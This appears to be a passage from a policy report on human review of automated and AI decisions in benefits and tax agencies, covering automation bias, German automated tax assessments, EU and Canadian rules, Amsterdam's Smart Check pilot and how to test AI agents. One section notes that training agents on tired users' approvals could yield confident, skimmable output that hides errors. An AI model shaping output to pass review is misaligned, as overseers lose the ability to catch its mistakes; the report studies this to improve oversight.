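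Several studies have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed research on AI tools that give reasons for their output, and counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine that found bias used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in, say, whether a stranger will reoffend. A few of the nine tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. Thirteen studies are not many, but the pattern is consistent with the findings from Allegheny, where trained staff were making decisions they took seriously.

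Earlier work had shown that people can trust a machine too much or too little. Airline pilots in highly automated cockpits missed problems that the system had not flagged. In other experiments, people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes stopped using it even when it was more accurate than they were, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of judges in Maryland who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. Reviewers can therefore be better at catching errors in one direction than in the other.

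AI advice can help staff as well as mislead them. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises the broadest evidence on the overall effect, a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while people creating something, such as a text, tended to gain. The combination beat the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

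### When review adds as many errors as it removes

Human review of a good system can achieve very little. Suppose software drafts 10,000 decisions and 5% are wrong. A reviewer reads them all and corrects 40% of the errors, but she also wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions, perhaps because she misreads a file or applies an old rule. She fixes 200 errors and introduces 190, so the total falls only from 500 to 490.

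| | Wrong drafts | Correct drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 500 | 9,500 |
| Changed by the reviewer | 200 | 190 |
| Wrong after review | 300 | 190 |

That leaves 490 wrong decisions. With *e* as the software's error rate, *c* as the share of errors caught and *w* as the share of correct decisions wrongly changed:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w* = 0.030 + 0.019 = 4.9%

If each review takes 20 minutes, the agency spends about 3,300 hours to reduce the number of wrong decisions by ten. An override rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were right. The agency's records would still look good, because a reviewer who changes 390 drafts is not rubber-stamping them.

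Small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal.

| Software's error rate | Errors caught | Correct decisions wrongly changed | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 2% | 7.8% |
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 40% | 2% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

This reviewer improves the results only if the software is wrong in more than about 4.8% of cases, which is *w* / (*c* + *w*). At an error rate of 2%, she makes them worse. The same mechanism may explain part of Vaccaro's finding, since a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to catch and just as many chances to spoil a correct decision. If Nevada's tool only just meets its contract, with 10% of drafts wrong, review is well worth having. A much more accurate tool would need better reviewers or a different kind of review.

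The formula counts all errors equally, although some do more harm than others. If the 200 corrections restored benefits to people with no other income and the 190 new mistakes were small overpayments, the review did a lot of good. An agency that wants to protect claimants could have staff review only refusals. Any mistake the reviewers then introduced would be an undeserved approval, so no claimant would lose a benefit because of the review.

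### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, argued in his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Wilson and colleagues quote his claims that such rules assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the rules "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". Green's reasoning is that an agency can adopt a poor system, point to the employee who checks it and avoid responsibility for the harm.

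The Allegheny study suggests that staff can sometimes catch the machine's errors. Screeners noticed many wrong scores, and the later investigations suggest the screeners were often right. But they had the caller's account, the original records and the authority to disagree. Australian compliance officers under Robodebt could also recognise a false debt, but their instructions did not let them act on it. Both offices would satisfy a rule that only requires a person to be present.

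The evidence from Nevada is mixed on whether human oversight becomes an excuse for bad systems. Officials have answered doubts about the tool by stressing that a person reviews everything, and the contract's standard would allow one draft in ten to be wrong. Yet the department also delayed the launch for well over a year because the tool was not accurate enough. The promise of human review did not stop the department from caring about the software's errors, though it might in an agency with a bigger backlog or a less patient director.

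Green's argument is strongest as a point about who must prove that oversight works. A legislature that requires human oversight, as the EU does for high-risk AI systems, could also require the agency to show that it works. Wilson and colleagues propose that anyone who hears "human in the loop" should ask what effect that human has and what evidence there is for it. They also call for more research, some of which they plan to do themselves, into who intervenes, what those people can see, when they can step in and how often they override the system. The arithmetic above is a reason to also measure how often the overrides are correct.

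### Tired reviewers and lost skills

Even a good reviewer may get worse over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper, argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs. An agent produces plans, intermediate results and requests for permission faster than a person can read them. Users who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Over time they also get less practice at the work itself and become less able to recognise a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

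The paper also raises a newer worry about training agents on user approvals, which developers may treat as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, this training will produce more output of that kind and make errors harder to see.

Much of the evidence comes from programmers who supervise coding agents, from self-reports and from studies of general AI use. This evidence makes the decline plausible in a benefits office but doesn't measure it there. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. According to the paper, however, a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. The difference is real, but an agency can reduce it by having the agent stop before any action that affects a claimant.

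The Allegheny study doesn't settle the question either, because De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test whether screeners became worse at spotting wrong scores over the 17 months. They also ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. The same concern about new hires applies to Nevada. Stanfield called the state's tool "somewhat of a training tool" and said that referees would not have to research the law as intensively. The award entry recommends it for introducing new staff to the job. A new referee could then learn unemployment law from the drafts she is supposed to check, including any errors in them.

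### Whether real review cancels the savings

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a British paper on policing, that a person can sensibly oversee a tool that produces a risk score because the person adds knowledge the tool lacks. A language model that summarises evidence or writes an assessment, however, does the analyst's own job. To find an error in its analysis, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out, so a real check saves the agency no work. This would be true even if reviewers never got tired. Relins and Birks conclude that an agency can get the full productivity gain only by relaxing oversight.

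Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo, "The time savings they're looking for only happens if the review is very cursory."

This argument is right that thorough review prevents the full gain, since any review takes time. It is less convincing that no worthwhile gain remains, because checking an answer is often quicker than producing it. The time saved depends on the type of fault, as the two that Nevada found in testing show. If a draft cites the wrong law, the referee can look up the section in a minute or two, which keeps most of the saving. If the tool has ignored a document, the draft may still read well, and the referee will notice only if she remembers the document or goes through the file. Checking for this fault can use up most of the saving, unless the software lists every document it has read and a simple program compares that list with the file.

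Relins and Birks also argue that nobody can properly measure the accuracy of open-ended text, since there may be no agreed standard for a good summary. That is a serious problem for a police intelligence report. But an unemployment appeal ends in a decision to approve, deny or modify a claim, and an agency can compare that decision with an independent referee's. This comparison wouldn't detect poor reasoning that reached the right result, so someone would also have to grade a sample of the written reasons.

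Their warning about "low-stakes" uses applies more widely. A supervisor may rely on a seemingly routine summary of an incident report to decide whether a child needs protection. They recommend that police forces prefer narrow, purpose-built tools where these are adequate, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have tested them on specific policing tasks. They also want an independent body to oversee that work. At a benefits agency with a long queue, a general pause would make claimants wait longer. The agency could instead avoid using a tool for any task on which it has no test results yet.

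### Designing the reviewer's job

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists remedies that an agency could adopt, several of which aim to make reviewers think before they approve. A referee might record her own view after the hearing and before seeing the AI's draft, so that the draft doesn't shape her first judgement. This would also create a record of how often she and the tool disagreed. It would take little extra work in Nevada, where the referee has just heard the evidence. The paper notes that users may dislike systems that slow them down, so managers would probably have to insist on it.

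Reviewers can also concentrate on fewer cases. In the example of 10,000 drafts with 500 errors, the agency might be able to identify 2,000 difficult cases that contain 300 of the errors. If the same reviewer read only those, she would catch 120 errors and introduce 34. The final error rate would be about 4.1%, compared with 4.9% if she read everything, and she would read only a fifth as many drafts. If the extra time per draft let her catch 70% of the errors instead of 40%, the rate would fall to about 3.2%. The other 200 errors would be in drafts she didn't read, so the agency would still need to check a random sample of the easy cases.

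A second person could check only the drafts that the reviewer changes. In the original example, that means reading 390 files instead of 10,000. If the second person restores half of the 190 drafts that were right to begin with, the final error rate falls from 4.9% to just under 4%. The risk is that changing a draft becomes more trouble for the reviewer than approving it. Managers could reduce this risk by also sending some approved drafts for a second reading.

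To find out whether reviewers are still paying attention, an agency can plant known errors among the drafts and count how many they catch. It can also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. The paper acknowledges that these methods amount to surveillance of staff. People who know that managers are timing them may also simply leave files open for longer. The paper suggests responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. It also recommends removing productivity targets that discourage careful review. Canada's tax agency, for example, gave call speed and schedule far more weight than accuracy in its staff ratings.

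Staff need practice without the machine to build and keep their skills. Suppose Nevada's referees wrote one in ten appeal decisions unaided, at three hours each, and reviewed AI drafts of the rest, at the slower estimate of 35 minutes each. The average would be 49.5 minutes per appeal, which still saves more than 70% of the original time. New referees would learn to write decisions themselves. If the tool also drafted decisions for the unaided appeals without showing them to the referees, the department could check how often the two disagreed.

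## Fully automated tax decisions in Germany and the legal limits on automation

German tax offices issue more than a fifth of income tax assessments without any official reading the return or approving the assessment. Once the taxpayer has filed, the workflow is fully autonomous. This is lawful under a 2016 amendment to the Fiscal Code, the statute on tax procedure, which lets tax offices issue, correct and cancel assessments by software alone unless something in the case calls for an official.

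### From the return to the assessment

Suppose an employee in Mainz files her tax return online. Her employer has already reported her wages and the tax it withheld, and these figures count as her own statement unless she enters something different. She adds information the tax office doesn't have, such as how far she commutes. Software then calculates the tax, and a risk management system checks her entries against programmed rules. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the state's public auditors, the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, gives as typical triggers an item that the taxpayer declares for the first time and a figure far from last year's. If her return triggers no rule, the office issues the assessment electronically.

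If a tax return sets off a rule, the software attaches a note to the case and an official deals with the flagged point. Officials generally leave the rest of the return alone, so the other entries go through much as they would have done automatically.

Tax offices may keep the filter's rules secret so that people cannot tailor their returns to avoid being flagged. The secrecy does little harm to honest taxpayers, because a flag only leads an official to review the return. Taxpayers can still recalculate their tax from the published law.

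She can also take her return out of the automatic route. Every return that could end in a fully automated assessment must have a field for information that the taxpayer thinks an official should consider. If she writes there that she moved in with her sick father in May and commuted from his house, an official has to handle the case, and the software doesn't need to understand the note. The person most likely to know about an exception can therefore report it before the decision, on a form she is already filling in, whereas Michigan's MiDAS posted its questions to online accounts that many people no longer opened. But the field helps only taxpayers who realise that their case is unusual, and someone who has misread a line on the form has no reason to write anything in it.

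The Fiscal Code sets four minimum conditions for the filter. Officials must thoroughly review a random selection of returns, and they must review every case that the filter flags. They must also be able to select any other case for a full review. Finally, the tax administration must regularly test whether the filter works. The random selection is usually 2% of returns. Rhineland-Palatinate, which handles more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, used 3% until it adopted the other states' rate for the 2018 tax year. At 2%, its officials must fully review about 26,000 randomly selected returns a year.

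### How many returns no official reads

The taxpayers' association Bund der Steuerzahler puts the fully automated share at 20.5% in 2023 and just under 22% in 2024. The states differ a lot, and so do types of taxpayer. Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025) and Thüringer Finanzministerium's *Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025* supply most of these figures:

| State and group | Year | Fully automated |
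|---|---|---|
| Baden-Württemberg, all income tax cases | 2022 | 12.6% |
| Baden-Württemberg, all income tax cases | 2023 | 12.9% |
| Baden-Württemberg, all income tax cases | 2024 | 15.9% |
| Baden-Württemberg, all income tax cases | 2025 | 18% |
| Thuringia, employees | 2025 | About 38% |
| Thuringia, self-employed people, landlords and others | 2025 | About 12% |

Baden-Württemberg issued about 747,000 automated assessments for 2024. According to *Steuer 4.0*, a lecture on the digital tax administration (Kube, 2021), officials often have less than 20 minutes to check an employee's return. At 20 minutes each, checking these returns by hand would have taken about 249,000 hours, or a year's work for about 138 people. The real saving is probably smaller, since the returns that pass the filter are the easy ones.

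Automation has not reliably shortened the wait for tax assessments. Employees in Thuringia waited 41.4 days on average in 2025, almost six days longer than the year before. The ministry attributes the increase to changed filing deadlines, which caused more returns to arrive at the same time.

None of this appears to need artificial intelligence. The University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* describes German assessments as fully automated with machine learning since 2017. Baden-Württemberg's finance ministry contradicted that, at least for its own offices, in an answer published by the state parliament, the Landtag. It said no AI application there processes returns automatically or triggers automated processing, and the risk management system accounted for the 18%.

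These figures are useful for judging a vendor's promise of full autonomy. The law permits German tax offices to automate decisions fully, employers send them income data directly, and their filter is well over a decade old, yet nearly four out of five returns still go to an official.

### What the auditors found

The auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate examined whether officials reviewed the random selection thoroughly. They looked at 1,164 assessments at four tax offices, 488 of them from the random selection. In 293 of the 488, or 60%, they found that officials had applied the law wrongly or had not investigated the facts enough. Officials checked the random cases no more thoroughly than cases where they had only one or two points to clear up. They asked for evidence or made other enquiries in only one case in five, and skipped simple checks, such as the distance from home to work, even when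 the entry looked doubtful.

The 60% applies to returns that officials had handled, so it is not an error rate for automated assessments. It is still a problem for automated assessments, because the administration learns what the filter misses by having officials check a random selection of returns. Suppose 10% of the returns that pass the filter contain an error worth finding, and officials notice 40% of those errors. The random selection will then show an error rate of 4%, and a larger selection will only make that wrong figure more precise.

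Rhineland-Palatinate could estimate the error rate more accurately if officials checked 2,600 returns properly instead of 26,000 quickly. With that smaller sample, they could measure a 10% error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. The state's tax administration has a reason to prefer the larger sample, since it also uses random checks to deter cheating.

The auditors also found that in almost 40% of the cases they examined, the office had not recorded the taxpayer's entries correctly. Often a figure was in the wrong field, or an official had changed it without marking the change. A filter that compares this year's entries with last year's can't compare an expense that was recorded in a different field each year. The administration replied that it had since trained its staff, that scanning had reduced manual typing, and that officials had handled most of the audited cases before the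 training.

In the faulty random cases, the state had undercharged taxpayers by about €184,000 and overcharged them by nearly €9,000, so about 95% of the errors by value were in taxpayers' favour. Public auditors may look harder for lost revenue than for overcharging, but even allowing generously for that, the pattern is very different from Robodebt's.

Officials also use their own judgement to sort taxpayers into risk classes. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) found that officials had no set criteria for this, which put equal treatment at risk. They also had to read the whole case to choose a class, which the filter was supposed to make unnecessary.

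Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) covers a similar dispute in Bavaria, where auditors had found the filter still flawed more than ten years after its introduction. The finance ministry decided against special quality teams for the random cases, saying there was no evidence across the states that such teams helped. The auditors replied that such evidence could hardly exist, since only North Rhine-Westphalia had these teams. The ministry instead trained its staff and began work on a comparison of two risk classes. By June 2025 the auditors considered their concerns largely met, though their follow-up contains no new error rate.

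The filter seems to help the officials who use it. It could handle at most seven rental properties per taxpayer, so officials had to check landlords with eight or more without it. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg (2020) found clearly more errors in those cases and concluded that the filter basically works. Landlords with eight or more properties also have more complicated finances, which may explain part of the difference.

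### Where German law draws the line

Outside tax and social security, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between outcomes, usually with the word "may". It has a margin of assessment when it decides how to apply a vague standard, as when examiners grade an essay, and the courts check that decision only for certain kinds of mistake.

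Tax and social security law have their own versions of the rule, which parliament passed in the same reform. Neither version mentions discretion, and both allow full automation only if the individual case gives no reason for an official to handle it. The social security version also requires the authority to take account of relevant facts the person supplies that the automated procedure would otherwise miss.

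The employee's tax return passes either test. The law fixes the tax once the facts are known, and nothing in her return is unusual.

Suppose a taxpayer can't pay because she has been seriously ill, and asks the office to reduce her bill. The Fiscal Code says that an office may set a lower tax if the full amount would be unfair in the individual case. Because this decision is discretionary, software could neither grant nor refuse her request under the general rule. The tax rule leads to the same result for a different reason: a request that depends on her personal circumstances is plainly a reason for an official to read it. Software could still collect the papers and calculate what she would owe under each option.

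A ministry can narrow the range of decisions reserved for human judgment without any new technology. If it instructs all offices in advance how to use a discretionary power, officials have little left to weigh. On this basis, the Fiscal Code already lets software add conditions to a tax assessment if they follow a general instruction.

It is harder to say whether a disability assessment may be fully automated. German authorities grade disability from 20 to 100 in steps of ten, using medical reports and a judgment of how several impairments affect each other. Two doctors could easily disagree on the grade, but the courts review it in full, so in the technical sense the authority has no discretion and probably no margin of assessment either. Read strictly, the general rule's ban would therefore not cover the assessment. Social security law applies instead. Under its test, a person would nearly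 always have to review the case, which is sensible because hardly any medical file is so routine that nobody needs to look at it.

The discretion test therefore protects decisions that involve a choice better than decisions that depend on difficult facts. The Californian cook whose employer says she quit is in the same position as the disability claimant. The agency has no discretion over whether she resigned, because that question has one right answer, but somebody still has to find it.

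### Child benefit without an application

Norway usually pays its universal child benefit without an application. After a birth in Norway, the welfare agency, NAV, takes the details from the population register and starts paying the mother, normally within two months. Parents still have to apply in less common cases, such as when the child was born abroad. In Estonia's system, which dates from 2019, the Social Insurance Board sends parents an offer based on register data and pays once they accept.

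The gain from automatic payment comes from reaching people who would never have applied. Suppose 50,000 children are born in a year and 4% of their parents would have missed the form or put it off. Automatic payment reaches those 2,000 families. If the register is wrong about half a percent of all families, 250 are wrongly paid or wrongly skipped. Skipping a family is worse, because the family gets no refusal letter to appeal against. The agency has to tell new parents when to expect the money and whom to contact if it doesn't arrive.

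Norwegian law also handles discretion differently. NAV may make fully automated decisions, but it may automate criteria that require discretion only if the outcome is beyond doubt, and the person can demand a manual review. This allows NAV to automate some easy cases that the German general rule would reserve for an official. It also gives the agency an incentive to treat more and more cases as "beyond doubt".

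Germany is testing something similar in tax. *Steuererklärung ohne eigenes Zutun* (Pappelbaum, 2025) reports on a pilot in Kassel, where selected taxpayers receive an assessment without having filed anything. The income tax assistance association VLH supports the idea in general but warns that taxpayers could lose out, probably because the tax office lacks information about their deductions. It has a record of a nurse's wages, for example, but not of the work shoes she bought or the 40 kilometres she drove to each shift. Norway's benefit is the same for every child, so its register already contains everything that affects the amount.

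### European and British rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The main exception for governments is a law that authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. Germany's tax provision is such a law, and its safeguards include the note field and the random checks. Decisions that use health data face stricter conditions, which also makes the disability grade harder to automate.

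In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding. The same reasoning should apply to a benefits office that buys a fraud score and nearly always follows it. The court did not specify what percentage of scores an office would have to follow. Allegheny's screeners, who often went against the score, would have had a better defence than an office that follows every one.

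The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate significant decisions in most cases without relying on one of the old exceptions, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. These rules apply unless a human had a meaningful part in the decision, so approval without real review should not be enough to avoid them.

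The British safeguards mostly apply after the decision and depend on the person asking for them. A right to human review on request would not have helped the many Robodebt recipients who never answered the first letter.

### Canada's impact levels and the EU AI Act

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the human role on how much harm a decision can do. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score assigns it to one of four levels. At levels I and II, where effects are moderate at most and likely to be reversible, the software may decide alone. At levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard to undo, a person must make the final decision. American food stamp law, by contrast, reserves certification for civil servants even in easy cases.

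Because losing disability support can do lasting harm, the Canadian approach would catch the disability assessment, which the discretion test handles badly. Its weakness is that the department scores its own project. A department in a hurry may well decide that a stopped payment is easy to reverse. The payment can be restored, but the claimant may have lost her flat by then.

The EU AI Act takes a third approach and regulates the quality of the oversight. AI systems count as high-risk if authorities use them to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.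 These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits.

Neither article generally requires a person to approve each case, so an agency could comply by keeping a human on the loop. Article 26's reference to "authority" still matters, because Australia's compliance officers lacked authority under Robodebt.

Robodebt and MiDAS, the two best-known failures in this field, would probably fall outside the AI Act. Both were rule engines, and the Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. The GDPR does cover such software, because Article 22 applies to automated decisions of any kind. An agency that looked only at the AI Act could conclude that systems like these need no human oversight.

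### Whether AI agents can widen the set

German tax assessments and Norwegian child benefit both run on fixed rules, as did Robodebt. The three differ more in their data, in who bears the consequences of a mistake and in how easily people can correct it. Fixed rules can also go wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which could exclude women who had been on maternity leave.

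The German tax office's wage figures cover the same year as the tax, and the Norwegian register records the birth that triggers child benefit, whereas Robodebt applied annual wages to a fortnightly test. Many tax returns end in a refund because wage earners have usually paid tax through the year, and child benefit also pays money to people. Robodebt and MiDAS instead demanded money from people who then had to prove that they didn't owe it.

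Getting a German tax decision corrected is fairly easy. A taxpayer can object free of charge within a month, and an official then looks at the case. Thuringia's tax offices settled 109,058 objections in 2025, many of them about property tax. The ministry reports 941 new lawsuits and says these challenged 6% of formal rulings on objections, which implies about 15,700 such rulings. Roughly six out of seven objections therefore ended without a formal ruling, for instance because the office corrected the assessment or the taxpayer withdrew.

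AI agents could help most by improving the data. German taxpayers now keep most of their receipts instead of sending them in, and officials seldom ask for them, even for returns selected at random. An agent could request the receipts, read them and list what doesn't match the return, so that an official could finish a thorough review in the time a superficial one takes now. If offices used it on every return, though, millions of people would have to answer letters they don't get today, and some would lose a legitimate deduction by not replying.

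An agent could also read the notes taxpayers write and pick out those that don't affect the tax decision. That would raise the automated share but weaken the best safeguard in the German system, which works because no software has to judge whether the taxpayer's reason is good enough. Parliament would have to change the law first, because the Fiscal Code currently treats any information in the notes field as a reason for an official to step in.

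For hardship requests, a legislature could let a software agent approve clear cases and leave every refusal to an official. The software's mistakes would then cost the treasury money rather than the applicants. Applicants would soon learn which accounts of hardship get approved, especially if they had their own agents write them, so the agency would have to verify a sample of the approvals. Germany's general rule would forbid even this arrangement, while a rule like Norway's might allow it.

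Disability grading is a poor candidate for full automation, however well an agent reads medical reports, because the facts are in dispute, a wrong grade can do lasting damage, and many claimants are too ill to contest it. An agent could still organize the file and flag a missing specialist's report before the doctor reviews the case.

If a benefits agency in the EU replaces its rule engine with an AI agent to decide claims, it will generally be replacing software that isn't regulated under the AI Act with a system classed as high-risk. From December 2027, the agency will need trained staff with the power to overrule the agent, even if it had no such staff for the old software.

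## How to test a claim of autonomy before staff are removed

Amsterdam spent about four years developing Smart Check, a predictive model for the first screening of welfare applications, and abandoned it after a live pilot in 2023. Few governments have tested such a model as carefully, and the city gave journalists its code and results.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each welfare application for irregularities and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people and be right more often. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*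 (2025).

The city's data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, but not on nationality, gender or age. In 2022 the city ran it on about a year of recent applications and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which governments rarely do, and found they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

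How biased the model looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
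| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. If one group's applications contain errors more often than another's, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. An agency should therefore choose its measure before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to pick the one that makes the product look best.

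The data scientists then changed how much weight different groups had in the training. The nationality gap almost vanished, and the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests. The city told the public, in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, that the model could judge better than an employee which applications to investigate.

The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications and contradicted that claim. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would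 have been easy, but it is harder to explain why the bias reversed.

Chance may account for some of the gap in wrong flags between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the 800 women and 72 of the 800 men, the rate for women would be 22% higher. A gap at least that large would occur almost one time in five even if the model treated both groups alike. The city would have needed about 7,000 applications to detect a gap of that size reliably. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months, which would have added roughly 5,000 to 6,000 applications at the pilot's pace.

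Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because he could not justify an algorithm that appeared so biased. De Koning acknowledged that the city could not definitely rule out discrimination. The project had cost around €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with Deloitte, one of several advisers that had approved it. In March 2022, a council representing benefit recipients had asked the city to drop the idea, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although it had found in its own analysis that they were biased too.

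Accounts differ on whether staff screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article says they did. Lighthouse Reports, which took part in the same investigation, says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with. Both could be partly right, since the Algorithm Register describes an employee checking each application the model had flagged. That check shows whether a flag was justified, but not whom a caseworker would have flagged without the model.

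### Deciding what to test

An agency can build on Amsterdam's approach in six steps: define the decision and the errors that would cause harm, ask caseworkers where the process fails, turn their answers into test cases, run a shadow test, run a small pilot, and expand the system's authority one case type at a time.

A test of an AI agent needs a specific goal. *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI*, a guide from GitLab, a software company that sells agents, recommends naming the workflow, the level of autonomy and the results that would justify going ahead. A state unemployment agency might ask whether an agent may approve claims without an official reading them when the claimant had one employer and the layoff is undisputed.

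The agency then lists the errors that would do harm and sets a limit for each. A wrongful refusal can leave a claimant unable to pay her rent, while a needless request for a payslip usually takes up an evening. The system should fail the test if it makes certain errors, such as sending a claimant's medical file to her former employer, however well it performs otherwise. Mondaq's *Contracting For Effective Agentic AI Pilots* advises buyers to separate, in the contract, faults that the vendor may fix and retest from events that pause or end the pilot.

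Caseworkers can identify many of the failure points. In California, they could have listed the addresses that were too long for the database, the red print that the scanner missed and the form question that healthy people misread. A manager could ask each caseworker to describe the last ten cases in which they had to correct the system or ask a colleague for help. Staff who expect the software to replace them may exaggerate the difficulties or keep quiet, so the agency should also check reversed decisions, returned letters and repeat calls. Claimants and their lawyers see other problems. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients rejected Smart Check, but its objections led the city to use fewer variables and drop age.

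General test scores cannot replace this work. Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* notes that agents' performance depends heavily on the setting, the users and the subject, so a meaningful test needs people who know the field.

The list of failure points then becomes a set of test cases. The Japanese version of GitLab's guide, *意思決定に耐えるエージェント型AIパイロットの設計法*, recommends including realistic tasks, difficult inputs with missing or contradictory information, and cases that the agent must hand to a person. UJET, which sells call centre software, cites advice from Anthropic's engineers to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A set that small can expose common faults, but it can't show that the error rate is low.

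Two experienced caseworkers should independently decide the right answer to each test case, and a third should settle any disagreement. Amsterdam admitted that the labels in its training data depended on subjective judgement, and a test can't be more reliable than the answers it's marked against. The agency should run each case several times, because an agent may handle the same file differently on another day. It should also keep some cases from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the product to pass them.

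### Shadow tests and small pilots

In a shadow test, the system processes incoming claims while staff decide them as usual, without seeing its output. When the two disagree, a reviewer who doesn't know which answer came from the software decides which is correct. The reviewer should also check a sample of the claims on which they agreed. In Michigan, the software and the investigators both relied on averaged wages, so comparing their decisions would not have revealed the fault.

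Amsterdam's 2022 exercise came close to a shadow test, but the experts reinvestigated the applications that the model had flagged, so it was a good measure of wrongful flags but a poor one of the errors the model missed. The good results for the revised model also seem to have come from past applications. If the city had run the model silently on a few months of new applications, it might have seen the bias reverse before anyone faced an investigation.

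A shadow test can't show how claimants will react, because the system sends them nothing. When Australian officials tried out Robodebt in 2015, about 60% of recipients never responded, and no test on old files would have predicted that. GitLab notes that an agent's recommendations give little evidence of whether it can carry them out safely.

The next step is a small live pilot. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (2025), a speaker named McNeese urged organisations to start in one part of the operation and to let employees' feedback influence whether they adopt, change or abandon the tool. The agency should assign cases at random to the agent or to staff and compare the results. At first, an official should check the agent's actions before they take effect. A named person should deal with the cases that the agent hands over,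 because, as FedScoop warns, an exception sent to an unattended queue stays unresolved.

The agency should write down in advance what would stop the pilot and send the results to someone outside the project, so that nobody can shelve them as officials did after Robodebt's trial.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the shadow test covers *n* cases and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that is occasionally wrong can get through a run of cases by luck. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

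(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

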